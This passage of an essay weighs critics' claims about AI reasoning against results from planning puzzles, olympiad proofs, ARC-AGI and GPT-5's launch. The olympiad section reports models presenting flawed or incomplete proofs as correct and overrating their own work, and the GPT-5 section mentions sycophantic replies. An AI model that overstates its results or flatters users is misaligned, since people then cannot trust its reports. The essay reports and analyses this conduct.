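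The results for new names and numbers only weakly support that conclusion. GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained part of the remaining effect.

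Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much a model's score varied across the 50 versions of the test. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But chance alone could produce a bigger gap. If a model has an independent 79% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its scores have a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.79 × 0.21) ≈ 4.1 points,

and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. In a revised version, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner who can solve a question should solve every version of it, so its score should hardly vary. That is a reasonable ideal, but the average scores had already shown that the models fell short of it.

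The irrelevant clauses are much better evidence, because they greatly lowered every strong model's score. Some of the clauses are easy to misread. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A pupil might well assume that the donation counts, since school problems rarely include unnecessary facts, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any pupils. The clause about small kiwis is not ambiguous in this way. But the drop in score was already shrinking, from 32 points for GPT-4o to 15 for the reasoning model o1-preview.

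Marcus, in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, concluded that there was "just no way" to build reliable agents on language models. Developers have since built agents that can finish programming tasks that would take a person a day, but they succeed only about half the time by METR's measure.

### Planning in plain and disguised words

Kambhampati's group tested planning with Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same rules but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones. A conventional planning program manipulates symbols without using their English meanings, so the new words don't affect it.

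Language models did far worse on planning problems when the words were disguised. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave models 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks each. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the ordinary language models, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the words back.

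A week after OpenAI released o1-preview, the group found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the words. It solved only 23.6% of a set of bigger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. A conventional planner solved all 600 solvable problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost, while o1-preview cost $42 per hundred problems.

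Valmeekam and colleagues had described earlier models as doing "approximate retrieval", but they called o1 an approximate reasoner. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group's follow-up, judged o1 significantly better but still fallible, and recommended pairing it with a program that checks its plans. Marcus cited the drop on bigger problems as another sign that language models lack formal reasoning. He gave less weight to the improvement on disguised problems, from under 5% to over 50%, although these problems better tested whether a model could reason from rules alone.

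Later models improved on both. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each system solved, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026.

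| System | Plain wording | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, a difference small enough to be chance if the two sets are treated as independent. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task through the disguise, so it may have remembered something about them. It never recognised the other four kinds, and it solved only seven fewer of those tasks when they were disguised. The comparison with the planners is less impressive than it looks, because each planner had a single processor core and 30 minutes per task, while the language models need large clusters of chips.

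The claim that language models can't plan without outside help is therefore out of date. The group's practical advice to check a model's plans has held up better, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user who doesn't check its plans may not find out which ones.

### Olympiad proofs

By early 2025, reasoning models did about as well as top students in mathematics contests that mark only the final number. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested proofs instead. The researchers began giving models the six problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced judges marked each problem out of seven, for a maximum of 42.

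None of the first six models scored above 2.0. Petrov and colleagues later added five more, the best of which, an updated DeepSeek-R1, scored 12.6, or 30%. Most errors came from faulty logic. Models skipped crucial steps as trivial, or generalized from a few small cases without proof. They almost always presented the problem as solved, and they graded one another's work poorly. OpenAI's o3-mini also overrated its own proofs, giving them an average total of 19.5, while the human judges gave them 0.9.

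Marcus recalled in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that he and Davis had discussed this kind of result in April. Marcus thought it important that the tests took place within hours of the contest, before developers could train on similar problems. Petrov and colleagues suspected the training method, which rewarded models for a final answer that a computer could check. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfies a problem's conditions, but gave only 2 as its answer.

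If the models failed because they depended on having seen similar problems, they should have done about as badly on the next new contest. If they failed because of how they were rewarded, training on proofs should have helped. At the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to Dawn (2025). The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. Five human contestants got full marks. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes how three people at OpenAI had trained a model to think for hours and write proofs without external aids. Because the problems were new, this result favours the explanation about rewards. However, *MathArena* (2025) reports that the ordinary models it tested scored below 40% on the same contest.

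AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score in July 2026. By then, publicly available models were close behind the special models. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models, all trained before the contest, on its six problems and found that Claude Fable 5 solved all six. In the tests that ran the models as agents, none of the eighteen runs with weaker models solved Problem 3.

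Models also still presented flawed proofs as correct. An Nvidia system officially entered the 2026 contest and scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), it solved four problems completely. Its internal checker and a separate panel of models also accepted its proofs for the other two, but the official graders gave those proofs one point each.

### The Tower of Hanoi

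Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a second study from Apple, became far more famous than the others. It used four puzzles that can grow without any change in their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

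T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five discs need 31 moves, 8 need 255, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. The reasoning models beat ordinary versions of the same models on medium-sized puzzles. As the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, at around seven or eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the reasoning models' written working began to get shorter, although they were well below their output limits. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

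Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited Claude Opus with most of the text. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed it as "an error-ridden joke", but two of its objections led Apple's researchers to revise their experiments.

Lawsen's first objection was that the models had run out of space. Apple allowed each model 64,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a model writes. If each move takes about ten tokens in the required format, 10 discs need about 10,000 tokens and 15 discs need about 330,000, so no model could have written out the solution for 15. The prompt also required complete lists of moves in both the working and the answer, which brings even 12 discs to about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the towers with more than 12 discs. But they and Marcus point out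 that lack of space can't explain the failures at 8 discs. Writing that solution out twice takes only about 5,000 tokens, and the first wrong move was usually around the 40th or 50th.

An accumulation of small errors may explain these failures better. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first part of a ten-disc solution, with the discs relabelled at random so that memory would not help. Accuracy collapsed in the same way as the number of moves grew, and a formula based on accumulating random errors fitted the results. A fixed chance of error at each move can't fully explain the failures, though. Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle somewhat less than 80% of the time. If its chance of error per move had stayed the same, it would have solved the eight-disc puzzle up to 0.8^(255/127), or 64%, of the time, but it almost never did.

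The other objection concerned a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple's marking program counted every attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases as well, but replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

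Claude almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, which fits Marcus's view that models depend on what is familiar. Lawsen points out in reply that the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is, because the Tower of Hanoi can be solved by repeating a simple procedure while the river puzzle requires some search.

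Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also included the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and it did not help. The models probably knew that algorithm already, so the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers and got the same result. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search, which can take many more steps than the solution itself. Only the Tower of Hanoi result therefore shows a model failing to follow a straightforward algorithm.

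Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the puzzle rather than list the moves themselves. According to Fudzilla, models such as Claude, Gemini and o3 did this for 15 discs. They could state the procedure correctly but could not carry it out move by move. Marcus replied that such programs are all over the web, and that a model can copy one without understanding it. He also counted the need for a program as another win for neurosymbolic AI.

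### From fragility to a lack of reasoning

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that Apple's study extended the argument about extrapolation he had been making since 1998. He noted that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. He thought that if a billion-dollar system could not do the same, the chances that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI were "truly remote". More than 150,000 people read the post, and The Guardian published an adaptation. The programmer Simon Willison thought the study got far more attention than it deserved, largely because of its title.

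Part of Marcus's argument is sound. A program that solves six discs also solves eight, because the procedure is the same. A model that solves six but fails at eight has not learned to apply the procedure reliably, even if it can recite it. Marcus drew the useful practical lesson that a developer who tests a model on four discs may wrongly assume it has a general solution.

Losing track of long sequences doesn't show that the models can't reason, since people who can reason lose track of them too. Marcus conceded that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but he answered that nobody would accept a calculator with human error rates, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a sensible thing to want from a machine, but his 2022 definition of AGI required only reliability "at least comparable" to a human's. Failing a puzzle that many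 people also fail does not show that a model falls short of that standard.

The argument is weakest as a forecast. When opponents suggested that bigger models might do better, Marcus agreed that this is always possible, but objected that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem. That is a real difficulty for users, but Marcus thereby conceded that the point at which models collapse can move. Neither Apple study shows how far, since each tested only models that existed at the time.

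### Open problems and newer models

Marcus ended his *Five quick updates* with a more testable claim, that language models are great on familiar problems without complications and suspect on everything else. He quoted a software engineer who called them "decent solvers of already solved problems".

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several problems that no person had solved. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. Both proofs passed a computer check. In November, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The training data can't have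 contained these solutions, so the engineer's description no longer fits.

The same models still fail often, as expected on problems this hard. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The company published solutions or partial progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Retraction Watch reported that month that a sign error had led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts a day after publishing them.

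Solving the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, and one illegal move means failure. Mistakes along the way matter less in mathematical research, because a mathematician can try a hundred ideas, discard ninety-nine and check the last one carefully. A model can therefore be excellent at research problems and poor at the Tower of Hanoi, which is why Apple's puzzles were a bad guide to what AI would soon achieve in mathematics.

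The 2026 reruns suggest that fragility has shrunk a lot but not disappeared. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), which later added results for GPT-5.4, used four sets of planning problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% on average without outside help. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with planning software, which raised its score to 100% on three of the four sets. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, and still reports that performance collapses sharply once a solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of.

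None of these reruns covers the strongest models of late 2026, and Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the most damaging result in Apple's first study. Testing current models on problems with irrelevant clauses would cost little. The test should include a group of people, to measure how many of them also subtract the small kiwis.

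## Critics' responses to o3's ARC-AGI score

Six months before Apple published its Tower of Hanoi study, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did unexpectedly well on ARC-AGI, a test of whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples. François Chollet created the test in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Language models had made almost no progress on it in four years, so critics had often cited it as evidence of what the models lacked.

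### The puzzles

Each ARC-AGI puzzle has a few examples, and each example is a pair of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. In one such puzzle, the first grid in each pair contains several coloured shapes, and the second is the same but without the highest and lowest shapes. The solver should therefore delete the highest and lowest shapes from the new grid, whatever their size or colour.

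Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand. They require only basic ideas that he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He published 800 and withheld 200 so that nobody could train a system on their answers. Half of the 200 are "semi-private", meaning ARC Prize, which runs the test, sends them to commercial models over the internet.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI, GPT-4 close to 0% and GPT-4o 5%, although programs that tried one combination of operations after another had reached up to 50% years earlier. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop offered $600,000 for an open-source system that could solve 85% of the private puzzles offline. The best entry that year solved about 54%, using a language model that its developers had trained further on many altered copies of the puzzles.

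### The scores

Chollet reported o3's results on 20 December 2024 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI ran the model at two levels of compute. At both, o3 attempted every puzzle several times, and the system apparently returned the most common answer.

| Computing budget | Attempts per puzzle | Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
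| Low | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| High | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are later estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Because the test had only 100 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for the lower score runs from about 67% to 84%. Even the bottom of that range is far above GPT-4o's 5%.

Comparing o3 with people is harder. An early estimate, based on some of the easier training puzzles, put the human average at about 85%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later study measured a human average of 64% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. o3 scored 82.8% on those puzzles at the low budget, but the puzzles had been online for five years, so it might have seen some of the answers.

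### Marcus's objections

Marcus's most important objection was that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles, whereas a person can attempt the test without practising on any. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he argued that viewers of OpenAI's video could easily have thought that o3 took the test without this training, especially since Altman said that OpenAI had not "targeted" the test.

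The training set is meant for training, and Marcus accepted that OpenAI had kept to the rules. Training on it could have taught o3 the format and the usual ways the puzzles transform their grids, but not the answers to hidden puzzles. Nobody knows how much it helped, because ARC Prize did not test a version of o3 that had not trained on the set. Chollet agreed that such a test would have been valuable. The objection therefore weakens the comparison with people more than the claim that o3 could solve unfamiliar puzzles.

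Marcus also complained that the graphs from OpenAI and Chollet left out rival results, including one from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT that fell about halfway between o3 and its predecessor, o1. The complaint was fair, because the field as a whole was much closer to o3 than the jump from 5% suggests. Chollet's announcement mentioned near the end that a large number of cheap contest entries could together score 81% on the private puzzles. But those entries were built for these puzzles, while o3 was a general-purpose model that had also set a record in mathematics.

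Finally, Marcus objected to treating the score as a step to AGI. He wrote that ARC-AGI was at most a necessary test, since it doesn't measure factual accuracy, compositionality or common sense. He was right, but Chollet had said much the same in the announcement, so Marcus was really arguing with the press and excited viewers. The ten tasks he agreed on with Brundage that month cover much more of what people mean by general intelligence.

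### Chollet's explanation

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that people would need to update all their intuitions about what AI can do. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even with the high compute budget, it missed about 9% of the public puzzles.

Chollet thought that an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs learned from text. Given a prompt, it fetches the program that fits and runs it. This approach fails when a puzzle needs a new combination of steps. He suggested that o3 instead searches through many possible chains of reasoning, written in ordinary language, while a second model rates how promising they are. In effect, o3 puts together a new program for each puzzle. He concluded that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these results.

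The part about searching was a guess, since OpenAI had disclosed little about how o3 worked. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought o3 could be a single language model that writes out its working, with no separate search. If Lambert was right, the improvement came from how OpenAI trained the model rather than from the kind of added search procedure that symbolic critics recommend. Chollet himself pointed out that o3's "programs" were English sentences. A computer can't check these by running them on the worked examples to see whether they give the right grids, as it can with an ordinary program.

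Chollet also expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a new version of the puzzles, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### What the critics had claimed before

Chollet had long argued that language models could not adapt to new problems, and that the best path to AGI was program search guided by deep learning. Two earlier studies tested ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles in the same format as ARC-AGI. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reported that people did much better than any machine solver, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that a large gap remained between people and GPT-4. Because these findings described existing systems rather than predicting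 what later ones could do, o3 made them out of date but did not show that they had been wrong.

o3, a system built on a language model, learned new rules from a few examples, which refutes the broad version of Chollet's claim about the limits of language models. The result does not refute the narrower version, that more pre-training alone would not be enough, because o3 was also trained with reinforcement learning and used far more computing power on each answer.

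Marcus's old argument that networks extrapolate poorly also implied that they should fail on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. He can reply that o3 trained on 300 practice puzzles, which brought the hidden ones within the range of its training. Testing a version of o3 that hadn't trained on those puzzles would have shown whether he is right.

### Whether models find the intended rule

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was amazed by the scores, but in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) she asked whether o3 had achieved them by using the general ideas that Chollet meant to test. A network can do well at a task without such ideas. DeepMind trained one to play the Atari game Breakout, and it played far worse when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which patterns of pixels called for which actions, without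 any concept of a paddle.

Beger and colleagues, in Mitchell's group, asked models to state the rule along with each answer. They tested the released version of o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, which has 480 tests of simple ideas such as "inside and outside". When the grids were written as numbers and o3 used a medium amount of reasoning, it got 77.1% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people.

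The models' rules were less impressive. On the puzzle about the top and bottom shapes, a person and Claude both gave the intended rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fit the worked examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. When the models could also run Python programs, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers.

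o3 usually found the intended rule, but it relied on shortcuts more often than people seemed to. The size of the gap is uncertain because, for about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would rise from 7% to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7%. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used the colour numbers as Gemini did.

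When the models received pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6% without Python and 29.2% with it. With Python, however, o3 stated the intended rule 40% of the time, so accuracy can underestimate a model's understanding as well as overestimate it.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found similarly mixed results for newer models. It tested models with public parameters on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If errors fell at random, a model with a 63.5% success rate would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles (0.635^10). The models must therefore have had a dependable method for some puzzles and a poor one for others.

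Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity even when their rules differed a lot. This counts against the idea that the models only match surface patterns. The activity reflected broader concepts like "inside and outside" much less clearly.

### The released o3

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again. Its report, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), said that o3 scored 41% on the original puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, o3 had returned answers to fewer than half the puzzles by the time the testers had spent more than $50,000.

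In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus compared the episode to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The comparison goes too far. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December, so the released model's lower score doesn't show that the earlier score was false. But Marcus was right that OpenAI had advertised a result that customers could not reproduce with the o3 it released.

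### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles. The released o3 scored below 3%, in line with Chollet's prediction, though this run did not use the very high budget he had mentioned. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24.03%. It relied on large amounts of synthetic training data (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

A year later, contestants had largely solved the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private puzzles in the results released on 4 December 2026, and that three other teams passed 85%. Size was not the main obstacle, since another entry, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard with 76 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as GPT-2.

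ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions that GPT-6 Astra played in September, launched in March 2026. Its score also measures efficiency, so 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a typical person takes. The best model scored 0.51% at launch. By December the leading models were as follows, with and without software that preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves.

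| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

The games also provide a test that holds the model constant, which Marcus's argument about Claude Code lacked. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the standard software. Part of the gain came from replaying low-scoring games and keeping the better result, but that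 can hardly explain all of the 82-point difference.

This strongly supports the symbolic critics' view that explicit models of the world are useful. It gives weaker support to their view that people have to build them in, because the language models wrote these programs themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes another remedy, reporting a large gain for the same model from preserving its reasoning and condensing long histories. Even in the standard software, GPT-6 Astra invented its own compact notation for the objects and rules of each game.

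ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. By Chollet's criterion, these tasks would show that AGI is still some way off only if they are easy for ordinary people but not for AI.

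## GPT-5: predicted disappointment and actual reception

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, eight months after it had announced o3. Marcus had predicted for more than a year that the model would arrive late, would not be AGI, and would still hallucinate and reason unreliably. All of this came true, and much of the press joined him in calling the model a letdown. He and many journalists also concluded that AI progress was stalling, a separate claim that needed different evidence.

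### Expectations before the launch

People had said so often that GPT-5 was about to arrive that in 2024 Marcus wrote a post comparing it to a delayed flight that keeps changing gates. In January 2025, he noted that fans had predicted its release throughout 2024, but it had not come. He predicted with high confidence that nobody would build AGI in 2025 and that hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would continue. With low confidence, he suggested that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model that year, meaning a huge leap across the board "as judged by community consensus". He thought companies might instead release models that did well where good training data could be generated and were only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere.

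That forecast was riskier than the others, because a single widely admired model would have refuted it. About two weeks before the launch, Marcus reissued his seven GPT-4 forecasts as forecasts for GPT-5. He also guaranteed that minds would be blown and that GPT-5 would "totally eclipse GPT-4", so he expected a much better model with the old faults.

Enthusiasts had promised far more. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", and Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. Just before GPT-5's launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star from a Star Wars film, which almost six million people viewed. On the launch livestream, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student, and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". OpenAI also claimed the model was "a significant step along the path to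 AGI", as quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*.

### A bad first day

GPT-5 combined a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model that took the hard ones, and a program called a router that chose between them (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). The router broke on the first day. Altman admitted that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users were soon posting examples of its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). The fast model probably made some of these mistakes on questions that should have gone to the reasoning model, but users couldn't tell which model had answered.

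VentureBeat reported that some bars in the charts shown in the GPT-5 livestream did not match their numbers, which Altman blamed on tired staff. OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning. According to Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get GPT-4o back, and within a day Altman agreed to let paying users keep it.

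The petition was a commercial problem for OpenAI, but it is poor evidence about GPT-5's abilities. Altman acknowledged that some people had become strongly attached to particular models. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less, which cut flattering replies in its tests from 14.5% to under 6%. It conceded that such changes can make users less satisfied. Some people may have signed because they missed GPT-4o's manner.

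### Scores and hallucinations

GPT-5 beat its closest competitors on many tests, but seldom by much. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that it solved 74.9% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in existing software, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 74.5%. OpenAI used 477 problems, so the gap is about two problems. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a 2025 mathematics competition, up from 88.9% for o3. It scored below Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a comparison OpenAI left out of the livestream.

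The measured improvement in accuracy was larger. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with web search on prompts typical of ChatGPT's users. GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and in reasoning mode about 80% less likely than o3's. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still confidently described them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

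These are OpenAI's own figures, and the first two are relative, so those two don't show how often GPT-5 was wrong. It was wrong very often on deliberately difficult questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% |
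| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with web search | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 30.2% |

Marcus's forecast that hallucinations would still be "common, and easily induced" was therefore right about difficult questions. It is harder to defend for everyday use, where hallucinations became much less common.

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model's reliability varied widely among tasks of about that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeats the same kind of task can therefore often learn whether to trust the model with it, but a user with a new task can't easily know in advance, which is what Marcus had said about the errors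 of both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### "Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming"

Marcus's first reaction, in *GPT-5 hot take* on launch day, was fairly mild. He saw "Good progress on many fronts" but no giant leap, and wrote that the model was "obviously not AGI". Two days later, in *GPT-5*, he called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" and said it still failed "in all the same qualitative ways as its predecessors".

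His evidence varied in quality. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess, which supports his view that language models don't reliably keep track of a situation. He conceded that it had answered several of his questions correctly and failed only when he tried images. But some readers said that GPT-5 passed image requests to an older image generator, in which case those failures are weak evidence about the new model.

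Marcus gave most weight to an Arizona State University study, which concluded that written-out reasoning is "a brittle mirage" that disappears outside the range of a model's training. The researchers had trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks so they could control exactly what the models had seen, but Marcus wrote that the study had found the problem "even in the latest, greatest models". Like his own experiments in the 1990s, the study shows a weakness of the method, but not how serious it is in GPT-5.

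He also admitted that he had wrongly assumed OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable. He "didn't think OpenAI would burn the brand name on something so mid".

Many people agreed with his verdict. On the prediction market Polymarket, the chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Wildeford's *GPT-5* reported a consensus among experienced testers that the improvement was incremental. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quoted a researcher who said the model was a disappointment only "relative to what people were expecting". The New Yorker asked whether AI might not get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether it was hitting a wall. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus collected such articles with "immense satisfaction" and reported that his own had received more than 163,000 views.

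The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, Marcus's opponent in the 2024 bet, as saying that people would naturally focus on applications over abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly", but restored it after he complained.

Marcus's forecast of how people would receive a 2025 model largely held. No model that year was widely seen as a huge leap across the board, and GPT-5 was strongest in coding, one of the areas where training data is easiest to generate. His July guarantee that minds would be blown was wrong. GPT-5 was overdue by OpenAI's own promises, as he complained, but it came 29 months after GPT-4, a shorter gap than the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

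### GPT-5 beside GPT-4

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that the disappointed reviewers were unfair to compare GPT-5 with models only weeks or months old, when they had compared GPT-4 with technology from years earlier. GPT-4 had led Epoch AI's composite index of ability for about a year. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Each improvement looks small when companies release them that often.

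By METR's estimates, GPT-5 represented an ordinary four months of progress, though its name had led people to expect several years' worth. METR gave o3, released in April 2025, a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the best model in August should have reached about 2 hours 13 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

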